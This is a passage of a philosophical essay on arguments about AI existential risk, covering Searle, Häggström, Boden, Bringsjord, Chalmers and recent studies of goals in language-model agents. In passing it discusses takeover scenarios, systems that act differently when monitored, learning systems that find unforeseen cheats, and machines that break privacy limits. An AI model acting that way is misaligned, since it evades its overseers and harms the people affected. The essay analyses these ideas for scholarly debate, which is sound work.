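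Deep Blue is a better example because it did work against an opponent. Searle had written that one cannot "literally play chess" without being conscious. Bensinger asked readers to imagine being trapped on a human-sized chessboard, where a robotic knight steered by Deep Blue might crush them. They would want to know which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how well it does so, and would not care whether it met the definition of a chess player. Similarly, hikers can predict what a bear will do without settling whether it is conscious, though the answer might affect how they ought to treat it. Bostrom's superintelligence is like Deep Blue, except that it can act on the whole physical world instead of a chessboard.

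### Häggström's z-desires

Searle could still say that talk of plans and rankings assumes desires that computers don't have. Häggström answered by giving up the word "desires". He argued that a computer duplicate that reproduced all of a person's outward behavior, which Searle had admitted was possible in principle, would contain computational structures corresponding to whatever produces beliefs and desires in the brain. Borrowing from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody, Häggström called these structures "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", with the "z" standing for zombie.

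A woman can come to want Manchester United to win the league, or to want humanity gone. Her duplicate can therefore come to "z-want" either one, meaning that it has no real desire but acts just as she would. Searle had to accept this or withdraw his admission that such a duplicate is possible.

For readers who found brain duplicates too exotic, Häggström used an ordinary chess program:

1. The program calculates a sequence of moves and assigns a value to the position at the end of it. The value depends on many numerical parameters.
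2. The programmers do not set those parameters exactly. The program plays a great many fast games against versions of itself and shifts the parameters towards values that seem to win.
3. After this tuning, it might give a high value to positions that combine certain pawn structures with "doubled rooks on the c-file", meaning both rooks in the third column of the board.
4. In games where those pawn structures arise, the program therefore tends to move both rooks to that column, though no programmer told it to.

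The program's ultimate z-desire is to win, and it has formed a further z-desire about its rooks because that helps it win. In Bostrom's terms, winning is its final goal and placing the rooks is an instrumental one. The program is just as hard to beat whether or not it *really* wants its rooks there. Häggström then asked why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not form a z-desire to wipe out humanity, if it foresaw that people would get in its way.

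The example shows that a machine without real desires can develop new aims that its makers did not foresee, but not that those aims are likely to be harmful. The chess program's aims all concern the board, and it cannot discover that it could also win by threatening its opponent's family. To adopt and carry out an aim such as exterminating humanity, a machine would need wide knowledge of the world and the skill to act on it. Häggström assumed both when he called his machine superintelligent, which is reasonable in a reply to Searle, who did not dispute that a computer could behave that way.

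Searle could also have relied on the phrase "all by themselves" and called the paperclip disaster an engineering accident, like a bridge collapse, for which the engineers were to blame. That reply would be consistent, but it would not refute Bostrom's warning that engineers might give a powerful machine the wrong objective by mistake.

### Bishop's "Artificial Stupidity"

J. Mark Bishop, one of Searle's allies, accepted Searle's premise but still expected an existential threat, which is the clearest sign that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Bishop taught cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London and had co-edited a book of essays on the Chinese room. In December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned on television that AI might redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and supersede humans. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a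 chapter that grew out of a March 2015 essay, Bishop replied that Hawking was both wrong and right.

Bishop thought Hawking was wrong because computers will never have the whole of a human mind. He applied the Chinese room argument to a Google network that had learned to pick out cats from 10 million YouTube images, and concluded that the network did not understand what it had sorted. His own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", holds that under a suitable mapping, any physical object, such as a cup of tea, can count as going through the same series of states as a given run of a program. If the run were enough to make a robot conscious, the cup of tea would be conscious too. Bishop considered this absurd, so he rejected the idea that running a program could make a machine conscious. He also drew on the physicist Roger Penrose's claim that mathematical insight is not computation.

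Bishop came to a conclusion about goals very close to Searle's. He held that a robot's apparently goal-directed behavior at best reflects what its designer wants. In his view, a robot that can't form its own goals has no basis for setting out to subjugate mankind unless an engineer programs it to.

Yet he also thought that existing AI posed a real existential threat, because it understands so little. He belonged to a committee that campaigned for limits on robotic weapons, and he feared that autonomous systems would interact in ways nobody intended. He gave the comic example of two pricing programs on Amazon that kept reacting to each other in April 2011, until they had raised the price of a scholarly book about flies to $23,698,655.93. His more serious example was the Korean border, where South Korea had installed robots armed with machine guns in 2010. If North Korea did the same, a minor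 incident between the two robot armies might escalate into a nuclear war.

The Korean robots had human operators in a command center, so the war between robots was speculative. Bishop's threat also differs from Bostrom's, because it comes from people giving weapons to machines that aren't intelligent enough for the job rather than from a machine that is too capable. Bishop's position therefore refutes the inference that a machine without desires can't threaten human survival, but not a narrower version of Searle's claim, that such a machine will not try to take control. The AI researcher Inman Harvey (2024) later made the same distinction. He described AI as tools with no motivations of their own and attributed any existential risk to the people who use them, since "the robots could not care less".

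### Whether open-ended planning needs a mind

The narrower version deserves a better defense than Searle gave it. Chess has fixed rules, a small board and a goal that someone else chose. A machine that took control of the world would have to work for months or years in changing surroundings, notice kinds of problem that nobody had described to it, and decide which ones mattered. People are the only things known to plan like this, and perhaps they can because they are conscious and have bodies to keep alive. If such planning requires feeling or need, machines without either will remain tools, even if they play chess very well.

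Bensinger conceded part of this in MIRI's reply. He wrote that an AI might turn out to need humanlike consciousness to match our ability to plan and to model other minds, because nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve. But he added that a conscious machine would not obviously be safer. If planning does require consciousness, engineers will either never produce a capable planner or produce one that is conscious and has real desires. Searle's argument gives no reason to think a conscious planner would be safe, and he had himself allowed that an artificial brain might be possible.

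The defense is also hard to reconcile with Searle's admission that a program could duplicate all of a brain's behavior, since that behavior includes planning. A defender has to either withdraw the admission or make the weaker claim that engineers won't build such a program with their current methods.

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) ties agency to autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains its own parts. Language models are computationally very complex but lack this organization, and making them larger does not supply it. On this view, existing kinds of algorithm will not have true agency "any time soon", though nothing rules out an algorithm that emulates autopoiesis.

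Defining true agency by self-production may be a good account of what is special about living things. But it is a reason for calm only if no other kind of system can plan well over long periods. Otherwise, a machine might lack "true agency" and still be dangerous, just as a chess program can win without "really" playing chess.

### Boden on machines that cannot care

The philosopher Margaret Boden centered her argument on need. She had worked on minds and machines for half a century at the University of Sussex and, unlike Searle, had long treated AI as a way of understanding the mind. The magazine Aeon adapted her essay *Robot says* from a lecture she gave in Cambridge in June 2018. It opens with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella who learns too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden wrote that this sets Marcher apart from other people but not from AI systems,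 "for which nothing matters". On whether robots would take over, she answered that "they certainly won't want to", a line quoted in her New York Times obituary, which Currier (2025) reposted in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*.

According to the summary of her lecture, Boden reasoned that people share certain needs, which are the basis of their caring about anything, and that they take up particular goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so she concluded in *The Future of Intelligence* (Boden, 2018) that they have "no real goals either". She meant this mainly as a warning about jobs and care. She thought a person can't truly collaborate with something that doesn't care, and that machines will be largely unsuitable where relationships between people are crucial. Those conclusions follow much more easily from her premise than her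 conclusion about robots taking over.

Boden came close to admitting this in an interview that November. She thought robots would not take over because they would not be intelligent enough, and because they do not want anything and so would not do things we don't want them to do. But she added that in trying to solve the problems we give them, "they might come up with solutions which don't suit us" (Boden, 2018, *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*). Bostrom's paperclip machine comes up with such a solution. Once she had allowed for this, her confidence had to rest on her first reason, that the machines will not be intelligent enough.

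A reply on the blog Conscious Entities developed the same point. Its author agreed that no computer of the time had anything like human motivation, and found the paperclip story somewhat far-fetched. But the author argued that learning systems were already finding cheats nobody had foreseen. For example, a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road.

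The blog also raised a dilemma for anyone who, like Searle, might trace human motives to feelings such as hunger. If the feeling of hunger helps cause behavior, it is part of the natural world, and engineers could in principle build something that does the same job. If it doesn't, a machine without it will behave no differently. Searle would have accepted the first option, given what he wrote about artificial brains. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions* reports a related objection to Boden from the psychiatrist David Silbersweig. He thought that a machine might come to have a meaningful kind of subjectivity, though it was unclear how anyone would verify it.

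Boden's claim that need is the basis of real goals can be read in two ways. It may be a definition, under which nothing without needs has a "real" goal. No experiment could then refute it, and it would have no bearing on danger. Or it may be a causal claim that needs keep an agent working towards a goal when circumstances change. This reading is more interesting because it makes predictions. Machines without needs should struggle to stick to their goals on long tasks and be poor at choosing goals for themselves. More training and larger models should not help much, but giving a machine something to keep alive should. It would be good evidence for Boden if these failures persisted as systems improved, and evidence against her if machines pursued goals steadily without needing anything.

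### Beliefs and goals in language models

Boden and Searle made their arguments before large language models were in wide use. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. By 2025, companies were running them as agents, which use software tools and act over many steps to complete a task. Whether these agents have beliefs and desires depends heavily on what one thinks beliefs and desires are.

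*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses relatively undemanding definitions of belief and desire. Beliefs are representations of how things are, and desires are representations of a target state or a ranking of such states. By those definitions, there are good reasons to attribute both to many AI systems. But a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, so whether its beliefs are stable is "largely an empirical matter".

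*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by taking the main philosophical theories one at a time. Some language agents store their beliefs and plans as English sentences and consult them when deciding what to do, so they satisfy even the theory that thinking requires an inner language. The conclusion does not hold on the view that a belief must play the same detailed role that psychologists find in humans, because these agents are built so differently. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) allows cautious talk of a model's knowledge, beliefs and desires but asks for more caution about consciousness. Searle would have rejected treating desires and consciousness separately, because he thought real desires require consciousness.

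His distinction between original and derived intentionality still has defenders. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, whereas a measuring device that gives a wrong reading is only malfunctioning. The paper applies this distinction to language models to discuss moral responsibility, where it may well matter, since whether a machine can be mistaken is relevant to whether we should blame it. But the decision whether to connect a machine to a power grid depends mostly on what the machine will do.

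In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a vocabulary for pursuing the second question, describing the models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that other philosophers define real belief by how we can interpret a system's behavior, and that Chalmers stipulates this as the definition of quasi-belief. In Congdon's example, Anthropic's model Claude seems to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. Chalmers's idea is very close to Häggström's, except that Häggström granted for the sake of argument that the machine had no real beliefs or desires, while Chalmers leaves that open.

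Attributing quasi-desires to an agent is useful only if it helps to predict what the agent will do, which is Dennett's test. It usually helped in *Trilemma* (2026), an experimental study of agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. After watching the first half of a run, the researchers could forecast the second half far better if they supposed that the agent had a goal. They made no claim about the agents' mental states, and found it hard to say whether an agent held a specific belief at a given moment.

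Predicting behavior well doesn't show what produces it, so other researchers have examined what happens inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent navigating a grid with obstacles to reach a goal. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could decode a rough map showing the agent's position and the goal's location, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what they decoded. The task was tiny, and the researchers noted that no method for attributing goals is established yet. Still, the result is some evidence that the goal is more than an observer's convenient description.

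The evidence on stability is more favorable to Boden. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi and Chowdhury (2026) tested a 2025 claim that language models develop stable values as they grow. They reasoned that a model that truly prefers A to B should normally still prefer A when A gains more of what makes it desirable. Even the most capable models they tested often failed to choose consistently, and greater capability did not seem to bring coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a related gap between the preferences that a range of recent models express and what they will act to get, though the researchers could not afford to test the newest models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that pressure from the surrounding text can also undermine the goals that people give to agents.

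Models also choose goals differently from people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a cognitive science task in which the learner decides what to work on. People explored gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The five included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025 and since surpassed by stronger models.

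Boden could fairly cite these results. They also weaken the case for expecting instrumental convergence in the models tested, because a system that drops its goal under pressure has little reason to protect it. But the results fall far short of showing that stable goals require needs. People have needs, and their preferences are often incoherent too. Ajayi and Chowdhury also asked models to choose between arbitrary statements, which measures values that nobody had assigned. An agent might be very inconsistent about those and still pursue an assigned task effectively, as a chess program does with no other values at all. Ajayi and Chowdhury also suggested that their test could be used to train agents to be more coherent. If that works, engineers will have made a machine's goals more stable without giving it needs.

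No result of this kind will settle whether a language model feels anything, but the argument for risk doesn't depend on the answer. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a completely unconscious system could still be dangerous if it can tell when people are monitoring it and adjust its behavior accordingly.

Consciousness might still matter to safety in a way that Searle did not consider. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues for building AI that is provably not conscious, partly to lower existential risk. An AI that believed itself conscious might conclude that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's, and that morality required it to favor AI even if that meant killing all humans. An AI with good reason to think itself unconscious would not reason that way, though people could still misuse it. The risk in this argument comes mainly from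 the AI's *belief* that it is conscious, so an unconscious machine that wrongly believed this could reach the same conclusion. If Searle is right that such a machine can have no beliefs, a z-belief would be enough.

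## Bringsjord's argument that belief in the singularity rests on faith

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, concluded that belief in the singularity has no grounds that a scientist or engineer should respect, though he did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

He and Alexander Bringsjord, also of Rensselaer, published an abstract of the argument in July 2011. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* called believers "fideists", people whose belief rests on faith and not on argument or evidence. The cognitive scientist Paul Bello joined them for the full chapter, which appeared in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2012. The editors let critics answer many of the chapters, according to the contents list on the book's website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Vinge and the futurist Michael Anissimov replied to this one.

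Bringsjord was not hostile to AI. His laboratory's publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes papers on robots that pass a test of self-consciousness and on building ethical rules into robots' operating systems. In 1992, he conceded that a machine would someday pass the Turing Test by conversing so well that a judge couldn't tell it from a person. But he gave no date, and he thought that any date should be very cautious. He criticized Alan Turing for predicting success without an argument, and thought believers in the singularity made the same mistake.

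### Weighty, unseen and far away in time

The three authors took their framework from the philosophy of religion. It covers events that are weighty (they would matter enormously), unseen (nobody now can observe them) and temporally removed (they lie far from the present). The usual examples in Western philosophy are the miracles of Christianity. The singularity also qualifies, although it lies in the future. The authors considered only the prediction about intelligent machines and set aside related hopes, such as living on without a biological body. In the paper's abstract, the belief they discuss is that the singularity will come within about a century.

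The framework allows three views of when a person may believe in such an event:

- Rationalism requires an argument. In its strong form, the believer must have an outright proof. In its moderate form, an "evident" argument is enough.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the event or being in question.
- Fideism holds that one ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, for example, commended assent to the absurd.

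The word "evident" comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's scale of how reasonable it is to believe something. A proposition is "counterbalanced" if the reasons for it are no better than the reasons against it. Higher grades include "beyond reasonable doubt" and "evident", and the highest is "certain", the grade of a truth like 1 = 1. Bringsjord and his co-authors added a rule that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. If two steps are certain and another is barely more reasonable than its denial, the same is true of the conclusion.

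These standards are demanding, but the authors applied them only to people who can follow a formal proof. They also didn't regard all religious belief as fideistic. Descartes and Leibniz gave arguments for God's existence, and the theologian William Paley relied on the testimony of witnesses to miracles. According to the chapter, all three would have considered fideism little more than wishful thinking. The authors therefore called belief in the singularity "a religious view of the lowest order", ranking it below much of traditional Christianity.

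The charge is most persuasive against people who were sure of a date. Besides Good's failed forecast, Chalmers listed Vinge's prediction of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of a singularity by 2021. Some of these dates came from extending trends in computer hardware. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, and that in 2010 nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Bringsjord and his co-authors also complained that they had searched the believers' writings and found no account of how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Someone who can't describe superhuman intelligence or say how anyone would build it doesn't have enough evidence to be confident that it will arrive by 2021.

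Yudkowsky, however, later marked his essay as obsolete and stopped endorsing the estimate. A fideist would have had no reason to do that.

### Chalmers's first premise

The authors needed to show that even the best argument for the singularity fails, so they examined the one that Chalmers had published in 2010. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
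2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will be AI far more intelligent still.

Chalmers set a loose time limit of centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

The chapter's objection to the first premise relies on the theory of computation. An ordinary Turing machine, which works step by step, can't determine for every possible program whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If it simulates a program that never stops, the simulation never ends, so the machine never outputs an answer. The mathematicians Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis described an imaginary "infinite-time" machine that completes infinitely many steps and then carries on. Such a machine could run the program through every finite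 step and then check whether it had ever stopped.

The authors asked readers to suppose that human minds have powers like these, that AI systems are only ordinary Turing machines, and that the process by which people create AI is no more powerful than such a machine. They wrote that it is then easy to prove that AI can never reach the human level. The suppositions don't contradict one another, so the first premise could be false. The premise is therefore not certain, and by the weakest-link rule the conclusion isn't certain either.

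This reasoning is correct, but it establishes very little. We can also suppose without contradiction that every bridge in Norway will collapse tomorrow, so it isn't certain that they will stand. To lower the grade of Chalmers's premise, Bringsjord and his coauthors would have to show that their suppositions are likely, or at least that we have no good reason to doubt them.

It is also odd to assume that human minds exceed Turing machines but that the work people do in designing AI does not. And if the brain is a physical system that does something no Turing machine can do, engineers might someday build another that does the same. Chalmers had made a similar point about earlier critics, noting that his argument does not require an AI to be a conventional computer.

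Bringsjord believed that people have powers beyond those of a Turing machine, and had defended this view in a 2003 book with Michael Zenzen. In 2012 he published a separate argument that the limits of Turing machines refute Chalmers. If that argument works, it is a much more serious objection, because it would show that the first premise is false for machines of the usual kind, not just uncertain.

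### Anissimov on human exceptionalism

Anissimov thought the chapter's substance was in its single paragraph about Turing machines, and he could see no basis for it. He wrote that decades of evidence from cognitive science, together with a preference for simple explanations, favor the view that the brain works like a massively parallel Turing machine. He said most cognitive scientists think of intelligence as a collection of rough-and-ready algorithms. By the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, so it could be intelligent.

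He suspected that the authors had started from an intuition that humans are special and looked for arguments afterwards. He called this "human exceptionalism" and gave examples of its past failures. People once thought that an immaterial soul directed their behavior, and that they were separate from the animal kingdom.

Anissimov's reply does not answer the paragraph he was discussing. Bringsjord and his coauthors had only supposed that minds exceed Turing machines, in order to show that Chalmers's premise is not certain, and even a very improbable supposition can show that. Anissimov's list of past mistakes is also weak evidence, since people can be wrong about the soul and still be right about computation. But he was right that the authors needed a reason to think the supposition true and did not give one.

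*Will AI Succeed?*, a later draft for a book in which Bringsjord was to debate the future of AI, reaches a more careful conclusion. The draft makes the case for AI, arguing that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. It concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. That leaves open whether it will, but puts the burden of proof on people who think mathematics rules it out.

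### From "not certain" to "held on faith"

Even if no one has a proof of the singularity, as the authors claim, it doesn't follow that believers hold their view on faith. A commenter called Normal_Anomaly made this objection to the abstract within days or weeks of its appearance, in the discussion below *[LINK] Charlie Stross* (2011), a post by jfm on the forum LessWrong. Most believers in the singularity think they need evidence and have it, whereas a fideist thinks he has none and doesn't need any. If the believers' evidence is bad, "the worst they can be is wrong". The commenter also pointed out that the abstract promised to demolish arguments for the singularity, which would be unnecessary if believers had not offered any.

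The authors could answer that they were classifying beliefs by their actual basis, whatever the believer thinks it is. Someone may say he trusts his horoscope because of its record, for example, when he has never checked that record. This answer has some merit, but it departs from their own definition, under which fideism is a view about what one *ought* to believe, and from ordinary philosophical usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* describes a school of thought that holds faith to be in some sense independent of reason, or even hostile to it. Someone who reasons badly about machines doesn't belong to that school. The term has long been disputed, and Carroll concluded in *The traditions of fideism* that it helps to resolve philosophical problems only when philosophers acknowledge which tradition of use they are following.

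A harder problem is that the framework has no obvious place for ordinary forecasting. Consider a seismologist who expects a great earthquake on a certain fault within a century. The earthquake would be weighty, nobody can see it yet, and it may be decades away. She can't prove that it will happen, but she concludes that it is likely from records of past earthquakes and measurements of the strain in the rock. If only proof, near-proof or direct perception can justify such a belief, she is a fideist, which is absurd.

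The framework also has weak forms of rationalism and empiricism, and the natural response is to classify her belief under one of those. But if she needs only an argument that makes its conclusion probable, so does Chalmers. Bringsjord and his coauthors would then have to show that Chalmers's premises are improbable, which the paragraph about Turing machines doesn't do.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord's best evidence on that point was the poor state of AI in 2011. They wrote that "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery of any computing machine" that attempts to use natural language, and counted this as a directly perceived fact against the singularity. The observation was fair at the time, but it was about existing machines and was not a perception of the singularity or its absence. If the failures of existing machines count against the prediction, their successes have to count in its favor,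 and the empiricist test can't require anyone to perceive the singularity itself.

### What a probability of 0.34 means

Chalmers wrote that he would not try to give knockdown arguments, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He put the probability of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". A yes-or-no test of whether he believes in the singularity can't represent this degree of confidence well.

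Suppose that a reader gives each of his three premises a probability of 0.7, taking the second and third on the assumption that the one before is true. The probability that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 0.34. The weakest-link rule is actually kinder to Chalmers than this. Applied to these numbers, it would leave the conclusion at 0.7, because no single step is weaker than that. Multiplication takes account of the fact that doubts about separate steps add up, so the conclusion ends up weaker than any of them.

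At a probability of 0.34, the singularity will probably not happen, and Bringsjord would be right to object if the reader announced that it was coming. But the case for risk requires only that superintelligence may come. If the reader also gave a superintelligence a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe by this route would be about 3.4%. If she gave each premise only 0.3, the probability of superintelligence would fall to 0.027 and that of catastrophe to 0.0027, or about 1 in 370, which is still a far higher risk than people accept when they board an airplane.

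The probabilities are invented, and a skeptic could argue for much lower ones. But the fact that none of them is 1 does not make the danger negligible.

The chapter's argument therefore bears on the first two premises of the case for risk, that people can build superintelligent machines and that they may do so soon enough to matter. It lowers the confidence anyone should have in these premises but does not make either improbable. It does not address Bostrom's two theses, which would be just as probable if everyone who expects a superintelligence did so on faith.

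### The note on Pascal's Wager

Bringsjord and his co-authors knew that people sometimes have reasons to believe something besides how likely it is. In a note to the chapter, they mentioned Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. Someone who accepts the wager may decide to believe even if the evidence is evenly balanced. The authors called this a kind of fideism "forced" by decision theory and found it fascinating, but did not pursue it.

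Bringsjord's argument leaves out the main question for someone worried about risk, which is whether to act. The answer depends on both the probability of harm from superintelligence and the size of that harm, so a judgment about the evidence alone isn't enough to decide. Chalmers had said that if there is "even a small chance" of a singularity, we would do well to think about what form it might take and how to influence the outcome.

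Pascal's wager is meant to produce belief, and many people object to it for that reason, since it seems dishonest to believe something because the belief would benefit you. But a woman can insure her house while thinking it very unlikely to burn down. Likewise, a government could fund research on the safety of advanced AI while thinking that superintelligence will probably never exist.

People who worry about superintelligence can still learn from the comparison with Pascal. His argument depends on an infinite loss, which outweighs everything else however small its probability, so the same reasoning would justify many absurd precautions. Appealing to the enormous stakes of superintelligence would have the same defect if its probability were one in a trillion. But if the probability is 1 in 370, or anywhere near it, the argument for precaution is the same kind people make about fires and floods.

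### Machines that read everyone's email

In another note in the chapter, the authors wrote that, in their experience, believers in the singularity tended to confuse intelligence with power, especially the power to acquire information and process it quickly. To show how the confusion arises, they imagined a scene like one in the film *Terminator 3*, in which machines connected to all the digital information on the planet suddenly break through every privacy restriction and start to exploit what they find. By reading everyone's email, the machines might detect plans for a crime and prevent it.

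Bringsjord and his co-authors thought this idea was coherent, and that such machines might even be likely to appear. But they denied that the machines would do anything fundamentally new, because computers already searched through messages and these would search through more of them, faster. They therefore held that the arrival of such machines would not support the case for the singularity.

This is a reasonable point about the meaning of "superintelligence". A system that can search every email in the world but can't plan, write or invent doesn't outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. The point is less reassuring about danger, because the machines in the example have overridden human restrictions and gained an enormous amount of information about everyone. If they had an objective that people did not share, it would hardly matter whether a philosopher counted their abilities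 as new. The note does not grant that such machines would make their own plans, so it falls well short of Bostrom's scenario. But anyone who accepts the note accepts, without any appeal to faith, that machines with great and perhaps uncontrolled power may be on the way.

In his reply, Vinge agreed that the software of 2012 would not become superintelligent by running very fast, but he thought this was the wrong comparison. For him, the hard part was accepting that a computer could run a mind equivalent to a human one, and he expected most people to feel the same. Once a machine had passed a demanding version of the Turing Test, he argued, we could imagine running it much faster. Vinge called that "weak superhumanity", and he meant it as a minimum, since he expected superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more than speed.

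A machine that works a thousand times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Chalmers gave the authors some support here, because he did not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence. Still, Vinge had given the kind of account they said they couldn't find. It was also hard for Bringsjord to reject that account's starting point, because he had conceded twenty years earlier that machines would pass the test.

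### Vinge on planning by scenarios

Vinge accepted much of the paper's description, agreeing that the singularity is weighty and lies in the future. He was not surprised that pure rationalism could not establish it, because he thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics. Scientists try to combine reasoning with experiments that rule out as many possibilities as quickly as they can. Technology forecasters can rarely do this, because they can't experiment on a machine that nobody has built.

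He recommended describing several possible futures, including some in which the singularity never happens, as planners do in other uncertain situations. Planners would look for early signs of each future and revise their plans as the signs appeared or failed to appear. A coastal city can prepare this way for several possible rises in sea level without believing in any particular one.

Vinge was untroubled that some of the people involved might be fideists. He wrote that if entrepreneurs had no faith in their projects, there would be fewer failures, but the world would also lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. This is sensible, but it doesn't support his forecast, because an entrepreneur's faith in a machine is not evidence that it will work.

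Planners who use scenarios can't take every possible one seriously, so they must judge which are probable enough to deserve attention. They therefore still face the question of evidence that Bringsjord had raised. Vinge's answer was to watch benchmarks. He pointed out that AI had already passed some significant milestones, and that people tended to call them trivial only after machines had reached them.

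### The programming milestone

Bringsjord and his co-authors had proposed their own milestone, a machine that could take a simple function described in standard mathematical notation and write a program to compute it. Vinge was interested and asked to hear more. He thought the computers and software of 2012 might be able to do this at least as well as people.

For example, let *f*(*n*) be the number of ways to write *n* as the sum of two square numbers. A programmer can read that definition and write a few lines of code that try each pair of squares and count those that add up to *n*. In 2012, a machine that could do the same for any simple definition would have impressed most computer scientists.

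By 2026, language models did this routinely and wrote far longer programs from descriptions in ordinary English. They still can't do it for every function that mathematicians can define, because no ordinary computer program can compute some of them, such as the function that determines whether any given program will stop. But people can't write those programs either, and the authors had asked only for simple functions. The models also hold conversations too advanced for any toddler to follow.

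Bringsjord and his co-authors were skeptics who chose these tests before anyone knew how they would turn out, so the results are more informative than milestones that enthusiasts pick afterwards. The results are evidence for Chalmers's first premise. They also have some bearing on the other two, because writing programs is a large part of building AI. However, a machine could turn any formula into code and still be unable to invent a better kind of machine.

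## Comparisons between singularity belief and religion

Bringsjord compared believers in the singularity with religious believers to grade their evidence. Many other writers have made the comparison more loosely. A popular joke is to call the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief among some Protestants that the faithful will rise to meet Christ. Floridi sorted the people who argue about the singularity into rival "churches". The comparison can mean several things, and proving one does not prove the others.

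Comparing singularity belief to religion can mean that its ideas descend from religious ones. If so, we learn something about history, and perhaps why the ideas spread more easily in some countries than in others. The comparison can also mean that the ideas meet the same psychological needs, such as relief from the fear of death. That would be a reason to check the believers' arguments more carefully, since people judge badly when they want something to be true. Or it can mean that people hold the ideas with the same lack of evidence, which was Bringsjord's charge of fideism. Only this last claim would show that nobody has good reason to expect a singularity, though it would not show that a singularity won't happen.

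One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. Chemistry descends from alchemy, but chemists have plenty of evidence. A doctor who says that a lump is harmless may greatly comfort the patient and still be right.

### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, gave the fullest account of how singularity belief descends from religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he wrote that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt alienated in this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same three features in popular science books, chiefly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

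Moravec thought the worst thing about a person's death was the waste of knowledge and ability. He and Kurzweil expected people to escape death by "uploading", or copying a mind from a brain into a machine. Uploaded people would live indefinitely in virtual worlds and could bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. The ancient writers believed God had fixed the course of history in advance. Kurzweil gave a similar role to his "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which technology improves exponentially.

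For *Apocalyptic AI*, the 2010 book that followed the article, Geraci interviewed roboticists and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. He also measured how far the ideas had spread and reported the results in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010). At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these claims. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. The ideas had found more support among politicians and donors. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak for a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Singularity University, which he founded with money from Google and others, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first graduate program.

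Geraci used Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in made objects as well as in trees and rivers, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots. Japanese writers gave robots a place in religious life but did not promise that people would become robots. Engineers in both countries knew the same facts about computers, so culture probably explains some of the difference in their hopes. But two countries are a small sample, and Geraci asked for much more data.

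His case is weaker where it rests on resemblance. He conceded that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, so the likeness appears only in hindsight. In an interview with AI and Faith, he reduced the pattern to faith in an imminent transition to a perfect world that solves this one's problems, a description that also fits many communists. He admitted that a scholar of religion may be inclined to see religion everywhere.

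Geraci did not offer these comparisons as a refutation. He wanted to know how the promises shaped public life "whether or not they are plausible", so a skeptic who cites him against the singularity is using his work to answer a question he deliberately set aside.

### Proudfoot on death and copies

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, openly criticized belief in the singularity in her chapter "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" It appeared in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection that also contained Bringsjord's chapter. She gathered examples of believers' writing that resembled theology. Kurzweil, for instance, had written that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and Anselm of Canterbury had said much the same in the eleventh century about the light in which God dwells.

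To explain the likeness, she drew on terror management theory, which holds that much of human culture helps people cope with knowing that they will die. On this account, uploading attracts people for the same reason that heaven does. Kurzweil, an obvious case, calls the belief that death gives life meaning a "deathist meme", and he has said that he will use advanced technology to resurrect his dead father. This suggests that grief has some influence on his forecast.

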